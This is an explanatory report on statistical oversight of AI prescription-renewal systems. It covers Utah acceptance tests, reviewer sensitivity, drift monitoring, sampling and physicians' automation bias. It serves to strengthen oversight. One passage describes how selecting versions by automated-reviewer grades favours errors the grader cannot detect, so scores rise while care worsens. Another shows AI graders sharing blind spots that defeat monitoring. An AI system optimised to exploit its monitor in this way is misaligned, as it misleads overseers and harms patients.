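*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. An official might multiply the highest plausible rate of wrong approvals by the highest plausible chance that a wrong approval injures someone. But if both rates were that high, the chance of seeing no events in either study would be 0.25%, not 5%, so the product is much more pessimistic than the official intended.

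These are good reasons not to treat 3/*n* as an estimate, but weaker reasons to drop it from a licensing test, because an informative prior would give the company and the regulator another assumption to dispute. In the study of 500 urgent-care visits, Doctronic's treatment plans also matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. That result might be strong evidence or almost none in a pilot of prescription renewals, since the visits involved a different task and Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. With the rule of three, a regulator can set a minimum number of cases without deciding how much weight to give that result.

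### When reviewers miss errors

So far the reviewers have been perfect. If they recognise only a share *s* of the wrong renewals, they will find errors at a rate of *e* × *s*, and the same derivation gives

*e* ≈ 3/(*n* × *s*)

A physician who catches 60% of errors therefore provides as much evidence in 250 reviews as a perfect reviewer would in 150. The table shows the highest error rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, when reviewers have found no errors.

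| Reviewer sensitivity | 100 reviews | 250 reviews | 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| **60%** | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **40%** | 7.5% | 3% | 0.75% |
| **20%** | 15% | 6% | 1.5% |

Imperfect reviewers are also less likely to catch a rare error. A reviewer who recognizes every error has a 22% chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 error at least once in 250 cases, and a 63% chance in 1,000 cases. At 60% sensitivity, those chances fall to 14% and 45%.

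Adding a second physician, as Nolla's pilot does, helps if the two physicians miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors, both miss 16% (40% of 40%), so together they catch 84%. But their misses are unlikely to be independent when they read the same file. Suppose a third of errors can't be detected from the file, such as one that depends on the creatinine result on another clinic's computer, and each physician independently catches 90% of the rest. Each still catches 60% of all errors, but together they catch only 66%.

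More reviews wouldn't help with the invisible errors either, because *s* is zero for them and no value of *n* can rule out even a high error rate. The only remedy is to give reviewers a second source of information.

Officials need a value for *s* to use the formula, and a small test with seeded errors gives only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. If *s* is 36%, finding no errors in 250 cases would rule out only error rates above 3.3%. A cautious regulator would use the lower figure or pay for a larger test.

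### The chance of passing Utah's tests

Utah's acceptance thresholds allow some disagreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows Legion at most 4 in 250 requests and then 9 in 1,000, and Nolla at most 5 in 100.

A factory faces the same problem when it inspects a few items to decide whether to accept a shipment, because chance can make a good shipment fail or a poor one pass. The true rate of disagreement is the rate that would emerge if the same physicians reviewed an unlimited number of similar cases. For any given true rate, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the number of disagreements stays within the limit.

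| True disagreement rate | Legion, at most 4 in 250 | Legion, at most 9 in 1,000 | Nolla, at most 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | 99% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| **1%** | 89% | 46% | 99.9% |
| **2%** | 44% | 0.5% | 98% |
| **3%** | 13% | under 0.1% | 92% |
| **5%** | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 62% |
| **10%** | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 6% |

Legion's first test separates a 1% disagreement rate from a 3% rate fairly well. But a system with a 2% rate, which doesn't meet the standard of more than 98% agreement, still passes the test 44% of the time. The second test would almost certainly catch it. By then, though, the system would be sending renewals straight to pharmacies, and physicians would object to about 20 of the next 1,000 after they were issued.

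The second test is hard to pass even for good systems. A system with a 1% disagreement rate has only a 41% chance of passing both phases. To be fairly sure of passing, Legion needs a true disagreement rate of about 0.5%.

Nolla's test is much more lenient. A system with a 5% disagreement rate passes more than half the time, and even one with an 8% rate passes 18% of the time. If physicians disagree with 4% of Nolla's recommendations, roughly the rate the company says it had before the pilot, the chance of passing is 79%.

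That figure assumes one verdict per case, but Nolla has two reviewers. Holland & Knight describe the threshold as concordance with the reviewing physician, and it is unclear from this description how the state scores a case when the two physicians disagree. If each independently objects to 4% of prescriptions and one objection counts as a disagreement, the disagreement rate rises to nearly 8% and the chance of passing falls from 79% to about 20%. So the choice of scoring rule could matter more than whether the threshold is 95% or 96%.

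Passing with the maximum number of disagreements allowed is also weaker evidence of a low disagreement rate than passing with none. With 95% confidence, 4 disagreements in 250 rule out only true disagreement rates above about 3.6%. The limit is about 1.6% for 9 in 1,000 and about 10% for 5 in 100.

All of these are rates of disagreement, and a regulator cares about errors. Let *f* be the share of sound decisions to which physicians wrongly object. The disagreement rate is then

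*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Systems with very different error rates can have the same disagreement rate. Suppose one system is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers catch 60% of the errors and never object to a sound renewal. Another is wrong 0.5% of the time, and its reviewers also catch 60% of the errors but object to 2.7% of sound renewals. Both have a disagreement rate of about 3%, so each has a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test, although the first makes ten times as many errors.

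Careless reviewing also makes the test easier to pass. If the first system's reviewers caught only 20% of its errors, its disagreement rate would fall to 1%, and its chance of passing would rise from 13% to 89% without any change to the software. A concordance threshold therefore needs a minimum reviewer sensitivity, which officials could check with seeded errors.

Whether a system like Doctronic's would pass Legion's first test depends heavily on what counts as a disagreement. TechTarget reported that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic's AI recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%. If each request for information counts as a disagreement, a system with that record would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. But a physician who asks for a laboratory result hasn't found an error, and the result might support the renewal.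 If only a final decision against renewal counted, the same system might pass easily.

The state's summary of the Legion agreement also leaves out what happens after a failure. A system with a 3% disagreement rate has a 13% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in five. Retesting is reasonable if the company has fixed something since the failure, but otherwise the extra attempts only raise the chance of passing by luck.

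Separate tests for each drug group raise a similar problem. If Utah applied Legion's first limit to nine groups of Doctronic's drugs, a system with a 3% disagreement rate in every group would have a 71% chance of passing in at least one. A better system, with a 1% rate in every group, would have only a 36% chance of passing in all nine on the first attempt. Testing the groups separately is still better than approving blood thinners based on results for blood-pressure tablets, but officials should expect some groups to pass or fail by chance.

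### Why "no missed hard stops" may prove little

Nolla must also miss no hard stops. How strict this requirement is depends on how many of the first 100 patients had a condition that should have triggered one.

If no patient was pregnant, under 18 or otherwise excluded, the system could not miss a hard stop, and it would pass even if it ignored every exclusion. If 5 patients should have been excluded and the system stopped all 5, the same calculation as before, with *n* equal to 5, gives an upper limit of 45% for the true miss rate. If there were 20 such patients and it stopped all of them, the upper limit would be 14%.

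Suppose 2% of the people who use the app should trigger a hard stop. The chance that none of them appears among the first 100 patients is 13%. A system that misses half of all hard stops would still have a 37% chance of missing none in those 100 patients. To rule out a miss rate above 5%, physicians need to see 59 patients who should trigger a hard stop, which would take about 2,950 patients at the 2% rate.

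A company could reach the same result sooner with simulated patients. Testers would write 59 cases in which the patient is pregnant, has severe acne or meets some other exclusion, and the system would have to stop every one. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take 299 cases. Simulated patients cost little and put nobody at risk, though they are probably clearer and more forthcoming than real ones. A woman who doesn't yet know that she is pregnant will answer "no" if asked whether she is, and the reviewing physician will see the same answer, so nobody in the pilot would count the missed hard stop.

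A pilot's results should therefore include both the number of missed hard stops and the number of patients who had a hard stop. "None missed" is useful evidence only when the number of patients is given, as in "none missed out of 40".

### Choosing how many cases to review first

A regulator can run these calculations in reverse and choose *n* from what the first phase needs to prove. If reviewers must find no errors at all, the number of reviews is

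*n* = *k*/(*e* × *s*)

Here *e* is the highest error rate the regulator will tolerate, and *k* is 2.3 for 90% confidence, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%.

The tolerable error rate should depend on how much harm an error does, and the risk scores in the Doctronic pilot could separate minor errors from dangerous ones. One way to set the rate is to divide the number of such errors that would be acceptable in a year by the expected number of decisions. Another is to match the error rate of ordinary care, though Utah's officials concede that national data on how closely clinicians check renewals are limited.

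The next table works through three hypothetical choices, with a reviewer sensitivity of 60% and three minutes per review.

| Kind of error | Highest tolerable rate | Confidence | Reviews needed, no errors found | Physician hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor, such as a less suitable cream** | 5% | 90% | about 77 | 4 |
| **Moderate, such as an overdue blood test** | 1% | 95% | about 500 | 25 |
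| **Serious, such as a dangerous interaction** | 0.1% | 99% | about 7,700 | 385 |

Utah's 250 cases are more than enough for the first row, half of what the second requires and far too few for the third. The list includes drugs as different as vitamin C and apixaban, so no single number can suit them all.

A rule that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. Take the second row, and suppose the system is actually wrong only 0.2% of the time, five times better than required. In 500 reviews, physicians would still find at least one error 45% of the time, and the system would fail. The regulator could allow 2 errors and raise *k* from 3.0 to 6.3, which keeps the confidence at 95%. That takes about 1,050 reviews and 52 hours. A system that is wrong 1% of the time would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but the good system's chance would rise from 55% to 87%. For another 27 hours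 of physician time, that seems a reasonable bargain. (For 1 allowed error, *k* is 4.7, and for 4 it is 9.2.)

The regulator then has to calculate how many requests will yield the reviews it needs. If the system escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, it will take about 690 requests to get 500 approvals to review. If drugs differ in risk, each risky drug or group of closely related drugs needs its own count of reviews. When the error concerns the medical history, prescriptions for the same patient should count once.

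A drug with 300 renewals a year would take more than 25 years to reach 7,700 reviews. For a drug like this, the regulator could leave it off the list or keep it under pre-issuance review indefinitely. It could also give physicians access to laboratory records, which might raise the sensitivity of their reviews from 60% to 90% and cut the requirement to about 5,100. Tests with simulated patients can include dangerous combinations that would take years to turn up in practice. Checking a rule that bars the AI from renewing two interacting drugs takes far fewer cases than checking the AI's judgement.

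The number of reviews and the number of errors allowed have to be set before the first case. Suppose a company could instead ask to advance as soon as it had 50 agreements in a row. A system with a 3% disagreement rate would have a 22% chance of qualifying on its first 50 cases, compared with 13% under Legion's rule, and it could start a new run of 50 after every disagreement.

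## Auditing random samples over time

After a prescribing system completes the early phases of its Utah agreement, it moves to a monthly sample, which for Doctronic is 5 to 10% of renewals. American laboratories similarly re-examine 10% of the Pap smears they read as normal. But two services that review 10% of their decisions can learn very different amounts about their error rates.

### Why the number reviewed matters more than the percentage

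Suppose an AI system issues 200 renewals a month and physicians review 10% of them. If all 20 are sound, the reviewers have ruled out only error rates above about 14%. If the system issues 20,000 renewals a month, physicians review 2,000 at the same 10% rate, and finding no errors rules out rates above 0.15%. The figures in the table are correct only if reviewers catch every error in the renewals they review.

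| Renewals a month | Reviews at 5% | Highest plausible error rate after a clean month | Reviews at 10% | Highest plausible error rate after a clean month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200** | 10 | 26% | 20 | 14% |
| **2,000** | 100 | 3% | 200 | 1.5% |
| **20,000** | 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,000 | 0.15% |

Ruling out a 1% error rate takes about 300 reviews that find no errors. The large service could reach that number with a 1.5% sample. The small service would need 15 months at 10%, and even reviewing every renewal would take six weeks.

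The sampling percentage affects how many patients an error reaches before a reviewer sees an instance of it. If physicians sample a share *p* of decisions and the AI makes the same mistake *k* times, the chance that at least one instance falls in the sample is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a 90% chance, the mistake has to happen 22 times at a 10% sampling rate and 45 times at 5%. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they see, it has to happen 38 and 76 times for a 90% chance that they recognise it at least once.

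These counts are the same for a large service and a small one, but the small service takes much longer to reach them. A mistake that affects 1 renewal in 1,000 happens about 20 times a month at the large service, so that service reaches 22 cases in just over a month. The small service would take about nine years.

*Beyond Time Saved* recommends that doctors who use AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded visits, check a random sample of 1 in 20 notes. To guard against automation bias, the doctor writes a short version of each sampled note before looking at the AI's. A doctor with 400 visits a month would make 20 comparisons, enough to notice that the scribe usually leaves out a patient's family circumstances, but too few to reliably find an omission that happens once in 200 notes.

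### Detecting drift

A small service could pool its reviews over 15 months, but the total would be hard to interpret if the error rate had changed over that period. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), which asked how companies and hospitals measure AI devices in use, lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure among the causes of drift. In a renewal service, an advertising campaign might bring in older patients who take more medicines, or a new guideline might make last year's correct answer wrong.

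In a national sample of US hospitals, only 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They want monitoring to include statistical tests of any suspected decline in performance, with a known chance of error.

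The simplest approach is to watch the monthly error rate, but at 100 reviews a month the rate varies too much by chance. Suppose the true rate is 1% and officials investigate whenever a month reaches 3%. They would investigate about once a year by chance alone. If the true rate then rose to 3%, each month would still have a 42% chance of falling below the trigger.

### A cumulative sum chart, step by step

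A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence from one review to the next, so it doesn't have to start afresh each month. Hospitals already use it to monitor surgeons. The person running the chart picks an acceptable error rate, *e*₀, and an unacceptable one, *e*₁. Both are rates of errors that reviewers find, so if reviewers catch 60% of errors, a rate of 3% on the chart means a true rate of 5%. The running sum *S* starts at zero, and after each review

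*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

The score *w*ₜ depends on the result of the review:

- ln[(1 − *e*₁)/(1 − *e*₀)] if the renewal was sound
- ln(*e*₁/*e*₀) if it was wrong

These scores are log-likelihood ratios, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains for surgery. A positive score means the result was more likely under the unacceptable rate than under the acceptable one. With *e*₀ at 1% and *e*₁ at 3%, a wrong renewal adds 1.10 and a sound one subtracts 0.02, so it takes about 54 sound renewals to cancel one error. The chart gives an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold *h*.

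Here is a short hypothetical run with *h* set to 3:

| Reviews | Result | Change | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1–60** | 60 sound | Stays at the floor | 0 |
| **61** | Wrong | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| **62–81** | 20 sound | −0.41 | 0.69 |
| **82** | Wrong | +1.10 | 1.79 |
| **83–97** | 15 sound | −0.31 | 1.48 |
| **98** | Wrong | +1.10 | 2.58 |
| **99–108** | 10 sound | −0.20 | 2.38 |
| **109** | Wrong | +1.10 | 3.48 (alarm) |

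The floor at zero makes the chart quick. Without it, the 60 sound renewals at the start would have taken the sum down to −1.22, and the fourth error would have brought it only to 2.25. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, justifies the floor on the grounds that a run of good results shouldn't delay the detection of a later decline.

*Debate* also describes a version that adjusts for each patient's risk. If the AI is expected to get 5% of complicated cases wrong and 1% of simple ones, a sound decision in a complicated case lowers the sum about five times as much as one in a simple case. Without this adjustment, a rise in complicated cases could set off the alarm even though the system was performing as well as before.

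The choice of threshold is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. For the rates above, the averages are roughly as follows:

| Threshold *h* | Reviews until a false alarm, if the rate is still 1% | Reviews until an alarm, if the rate has risen to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 750 | 110 |
| **3** | 2,600 | 185 |
| **4** | 7,800 | 260 |

With 200 reviews a month and a threshold of 3, officials would investigate a false alarm about once every 13 months and detect a tripled error rate in about four weeks. With 20 reviews a month and the same threshold, they would take nine months to detect the change. A small service would do better with a threshold of 2, which shortens the delay to five or six months and still gives a false alarm only about once every three years.

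CUSUM charts have done well in simulations with clinical AI. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one to track the share of cancers a system detected, and reports few false alarms and short delays. But *KAISEN* (2026), which tested alarms on clinical risk models, found that a strict threshold missed some changes entirely. The average delay excludes those misses, which makes the threshold look better than it is. The paper recommends no default and advises setting a tolerable rate of false alarms in advance, calibrating the threshold on the population where the system will run, and recalibrating if that population changes.

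There is less evidence from live services. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, found only a few strong studies of monitoring AI in use, mostly from wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology.

### When to stop intensive review

A CUSUM chart suits a system that will run indefinitely. For a one-off decision, such as whether to move a drug group out of pre-issuance review, auditors can instead use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It adds up the same scores, but with no floor and with two boundaries. The system fails if the sum reaches the upper boundary and passes if it reaches the lower one. Reviews continue until one of these happens.

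For a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the boundaries are at about +2.94 and −2.94. With the rates used above, a system would pass after 145 sound renewals in a row and fail if it made three errors in the first 20 reviews. Testing a system with a true error rate of 1% would take about 300 reviews on average, compared with a little over 500 for a fixed-length test with the same chances of error.

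Stopping early is legitimate here, unlike advancing after 50 agreements in a row, because the boundaries are set beforehand and the sum includes every error since the first case. But a system that passes after 145 reviews has only been tested for an error rate of 1% against one of 3%. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.3% takes about ten times as many cases.

### Whether a software update should restart the count

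Pooling reviews from before and after an update makes sense only if the update did not change the error rate. A thousand favorable reviews of an old model are weak evidence about its replacement. But a company that had to restart its audit after every correction to a drug list might never finish it, or might delay corrections that would make patients safer.

Small changes to an AI system can greatly change its output. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) describe an audit of three commercial scribes in which an AI model was used to confirm suspected errors in the notes. Rewording the model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They argue that a product becomes a new version when its vendor updates the underlying model, even if it keeps the same name.

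A company can check a new version by running it on stored cases. If it reaches a different decision on 150 of 10,000 old requests, physicians can read those 150 in under eight hours. They don't need to reread the other 9,850, because only the changed decisions can affect the error rate on the stored cases. The company could restart the count if the share of changed decisions exceeds a preset limit, or if the new version is wrong more often than the old one on the cases where they differ.

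This works less well for a system that interviews patients, because the new version might ask different questions and the stored answers don't include what patients would have replied. After a change to the underlying model, it seems safer to return at least one batch of live renewals to physician review before issue.

After an update, starting the CUSUM chart at half the threshold, or at the current sum if that is higher, helps it detect a decline sooner. Resetting the sum to zero would discard evidence of a decline that had already begun. With the threshold *h* at 3, starting at 1.5 instead of 0 cuts the average delay in detecting a 3% rate from about 185 reviews to 130, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 2,600 to 2,400.

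A company may not know about an update if another firm supplies the model. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. The options range from an entry in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends that manufacturers rerun a fixed set of test cases every night. Innolitics sells this kind of work to manufacturers, but the idea is sensible because it would catch an unannounced change in how the model handles those cases.

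Performance can also decline when nobody has changed the software (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), so version tracking can't replace the monthly sample. In its paper, the FDA suggests periodic retesting, sample-based review by clinicians and monitoring for drift, and asks whether manufacturers that do these things could bring a device to market with less evidence. Lenz says the agency has in practice been reluctant to allow this. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), none of this is binding, and the paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each level of risk requires. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

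### Which cases to sample

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of review. This makes the overall error rate easy to estimate, but physicians spend most of their review time on common, low-risk drugs. If a service issues 1,800 low-risk and 200 high-risk renewals in a month, a 10% random sample would contain about 180 low-risk renewals and only about 20 high-risk ones.

A risk-stratified sample includes a set number of decisions from each risk group. If physicians review 100 decisions from each group and find no errors in those for high-risk drugs, they can rule out an error rate above 3% for those drugs, instead of only above 14%.

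The overall rate then needs weighting. Say the reviewers find 1 error among the low-risk cases and 6 among the high-risk ones. The raw rate is 7 in 200, or 3.5%, which is far too high because half the sample came from a tenth of the renewals. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of all decisions:

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 6%) = 1.5%

Equivalently, each low-risk review represents 18 renewals and each high-risk review represents 2, so the estimated number of wrong renewals is (1 × 18) + (6 × 2) = 30 out of 2,000. The overall estimate is slightly less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size, with a standard error of 0.93 percentage points instead of 0.86. This small loss of precision is worth accepting because the sample provides much more information about the high-risk drugs. The "structured sampling approach" in Doctronic's contract could mean a design like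 this, which would be a good one if the company recorded each case's chance of selection.

In a triggered sample, something about the case prompts the review, such as an adverse event or a pharmacist's query. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software that reads prostate biopsies, also proposes triggers for the whole system, including a rise in missed cancers or worse results after a model update. Triggered review finds more errors per hour than random review, and any case in which a patient was hurt should be reviewed. But a triggered sample can't be weighted to give the overall error rate, because cases that trigger nothing are never selected.

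### What happens when physicians review only flagged cases

Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. Suppose an AI system issues 10,000 renewals, of which 100 are wrong, and a screening program flags 300 as suspicious. Physicians review those 300 and confirm 60 errors. If nobody reviews the rest, the recorded error rate is 0.6% instead of 1%. The screening program also appears to have caught every error, because the only known errors are among the renewals it flagged.

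To correct this, physicians need to review a random sample of the 9,700 unflagged renewals. Forty of those are wrong, so a sample of 500 should contain about 2 errors. If it does, scaling up to all 9,700 gives an estimate of 39 missed errors, which lowers the program's estimated sensitivity from 100% to about 61%.

That estimate is rough because it rests on only 2 errors in 500. The number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140, which puts the program's sensitivity between 30% and 92%. Still, with 25 hours of physician time, the audit replaced a misleading figure with a range that reflects the uncertainty.

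Radiology faces the same problem when AI reports scans without a radiologist. Hospitals normally find errors by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which is impossible if no radiologist reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI calls normal. The paper considers adverse event reports insufficient on their own because people rarely file them for medical devices.

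If physicians adjudicate only the cases where two reviewers disagree, they never see those where both made the same mistake. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors also review a random sample of agreements without knowing the earlier verdict.

### Combining automated reviewers with a physician sample

An automated reviewer is an AI model that grades another system's decisions. It can read every case, as Doctronic has promised its own will, but its grades contain mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a random physician sample to correct for them. The estimated error rate is

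*F* + (*P* − *f*)

*F* is the share of all decisions that the automated reviewer marks as wrong. In the physician sample, *P* is the share that physicians mark as wrong, and *f* is the share that the automated reviewer marks as wrong.

Suppose the automated reviewer marks 400 of 20,000 renewals as wrong, so *F* is 2.0%. Physicians read a random 500 and mark 10 as wrong (2.0%), while the automated reviewer marked 11 of the same 500 as wrong (2.2%). The estimate is 2.0% + (2.0% − 2.2%) = 1.8%.

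Adding the automated reviewer makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the physicians and the automated reviewer both flagged 8 wrong renewals in the sample, the physicians alone found 2 more, and the automated reviewer alone objected to 3 others. The 95% interval would then run from about 0.9% to 2.7%. The physicians' 500 reviews alone would give 0.8% to 3.2%, and they would have to review about 980 cases to match the narrower interval.

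A poor automated reviewer can make the estimate less precise. If it had raised 12 false objections in the sample instead of 3, the formula would have given a wider interval than the physicians' reviews alone. PPI++, a later version of the method, solves this by giving the automated grades less weight when they are less accurate.

Physicians can save more time by reviewing mainly the cases where the automated grade is least certain. The correction for each reviewed case is then divided by that case's chance of selection, so a case with a 5% chance counts 20 times and a case with a 50% chance counts twice. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this approach to several automated reviewers of different cost and accuracy, and compared using several with using one.

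In one test, an AI model summarised patients' laboratory results on admission, and two other models checked the summaries against records that the researchers had sometimes altered. At the budget where the two single-model methods performed equally well, combining them made the interval about 10% narrower. Because an interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, achieving the same gain by adding physician reviews would take roughly a quarter more of them. In another test, which estimated how common thyroid disease was, the improvement reached about 40% at the smallest budget.

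The method needs an initial set of fully reviewed cases to estimate where the automated grades are uncertain, and drift can make those estimates obsolete. Brawand and colleagues also warn that poor estimates of uncertainty could lead physicians to sample too few patients from some groups, which might hide a decline in those groups' care. Every case still needs some chance of selection, however confident the automated reviewer is.

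### Where shared blind spots defeat the correction

AI models seem particularly bad at detecting missing information. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight designs for automated reviewers could barely distinguish an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In a separate evaluation of a system for children's care, automated reviewers passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. These automated reviewers also agreed more with one another than with the physicians, so a panel of several models may add little.

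Training improves AI grading to some extent. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) improved a small model's grading with 93 physician-scored answers from only two cases, and the resulting system reproduced the main findings of five earlier physician-graded studies. The paper also found that a different set of graders can have difficulty reproducing results from small physician panels. This matters for prediction-powered inference because it treats the physician's verdict as the truth.

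*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this research, favours automated reviewers that handle routine grading and pass uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts. This is efficient, but an automated reviewer can't refer a failure to an expert if it doesn't detect it. The random sample is meant to catch those failures, but it may be too small to catch rare ones. If an error affects 1 renewal in 1,000 and the automated reviewer misses every instance, a random sample of 500 renewals reviewed by physicians has a 61% chance of containing none.

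The risk grows if a company uses the automated grades to improve its product. Each time it keeps the version with the highest grades, it favours errors that the automated reviewer fails to detect. The grades can then keep rising while care gets worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend testing each such change on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are reading. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, and Innolitics reports that the agency would expect an AI adjudicator to be as independent as a human one.

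A random sample can't correct for errors that the physicians reviewing it also miss. In the earlier metformin example, an automated reviewer would approve the renewal just as the physician did, so the correction for that case is zero. The calculation then produces a narrower interval around an error rate that omits this error. Obtaining the missing creatinine results for 50 randomly chosen metformin renewals would reveal more about these errors than having physicians read another 500 of the same incomplete files. If all 50 results supported renewal, they would rule out a rate of such errors above about 6%.

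## Experiments on whether physicians catch AI errors before issue

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that physicians notice 60% of an AI system's errors. Researchers can measure this rate directly by giving physicians AI output with deliberately inserted errors and counting how many they correct. In the experiment that most resembles review before issue, physicians corrected only about a third of the errors.

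Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to edit and send AI-drafted replies to 18 simulated patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
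- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all of them. At least 13 missed any given error. Depending on the error, 35 to 45% of the physicians sent the draft unchanged. Only five noticed the error in the ketoacidosis reply.

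If reviewers catch a third of errors, 250 reviews that find no errors rule out only error rates above about 3.6%, three times the limit if they caught every error. The one-third estimate is rough because it rests on four errors, and some physicians may have noticed a typo but thought it wasn't worth fixing. That explanation is less likely for the missed ketoacidosis.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use. A company that asked its reviewers whether the review was going well would probably have been reassured.

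### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

Physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of AI can still follow its mistakes. In *Trust or Verify*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial for physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, which the researchers meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

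In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

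These averages probably understate the harm from a wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases and the three sound recommendations didn't lower them, physicians lost about 28 points on the three cases with flawed recommendations. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, and its errors can't have misled the rest. A physician who reviews an AI's decision before issue usually sees it whether or not they want the AI's advice.

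Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that every participant in the trial had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore doesn't show that the course was useless.

### What has changed since the experiments of 2023

Researchers had already found large effects with older kinds of AI advice. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly, as reported in Sánchez's review.

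| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms.

In the same year, Jabbour and colleagues tested recommendations from a systematically biased AI model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

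A radiologist who misreads a mammogram shown with a wrong AI suggestion might have misread it without the suggestion. To account for this, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer each question before seeing the AI's answer and the sources it cited, then let them change their answers. The researchers used the AI's own mistakes instead of inserting errors.

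With the AI's help, physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in the other 17.

Whether physicians kept their own answer depended heavily on the AI's citations. They kept it in 8 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Some of this gap may exist because physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive read its sources more generously. The researchers tried to prevent this by telling participants to judge the sources separately from the answer.

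Physicians may follow wrong advice from people almost as readily as wrong advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice, which would also affect a physician checking a colleague's work.

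### Anchoring on a finished draft

A physician who answers a patient's message from scratch starts with the symptoms and thinks about what could cause them. A physician who is given a finished draft sees a conclusion first and only has to decide whether the symptoms fit it. If the draft attributes vomiting to a stomach bug, the physician might find that plausible, improve the wording and send the reply without considering ketoacidosis.

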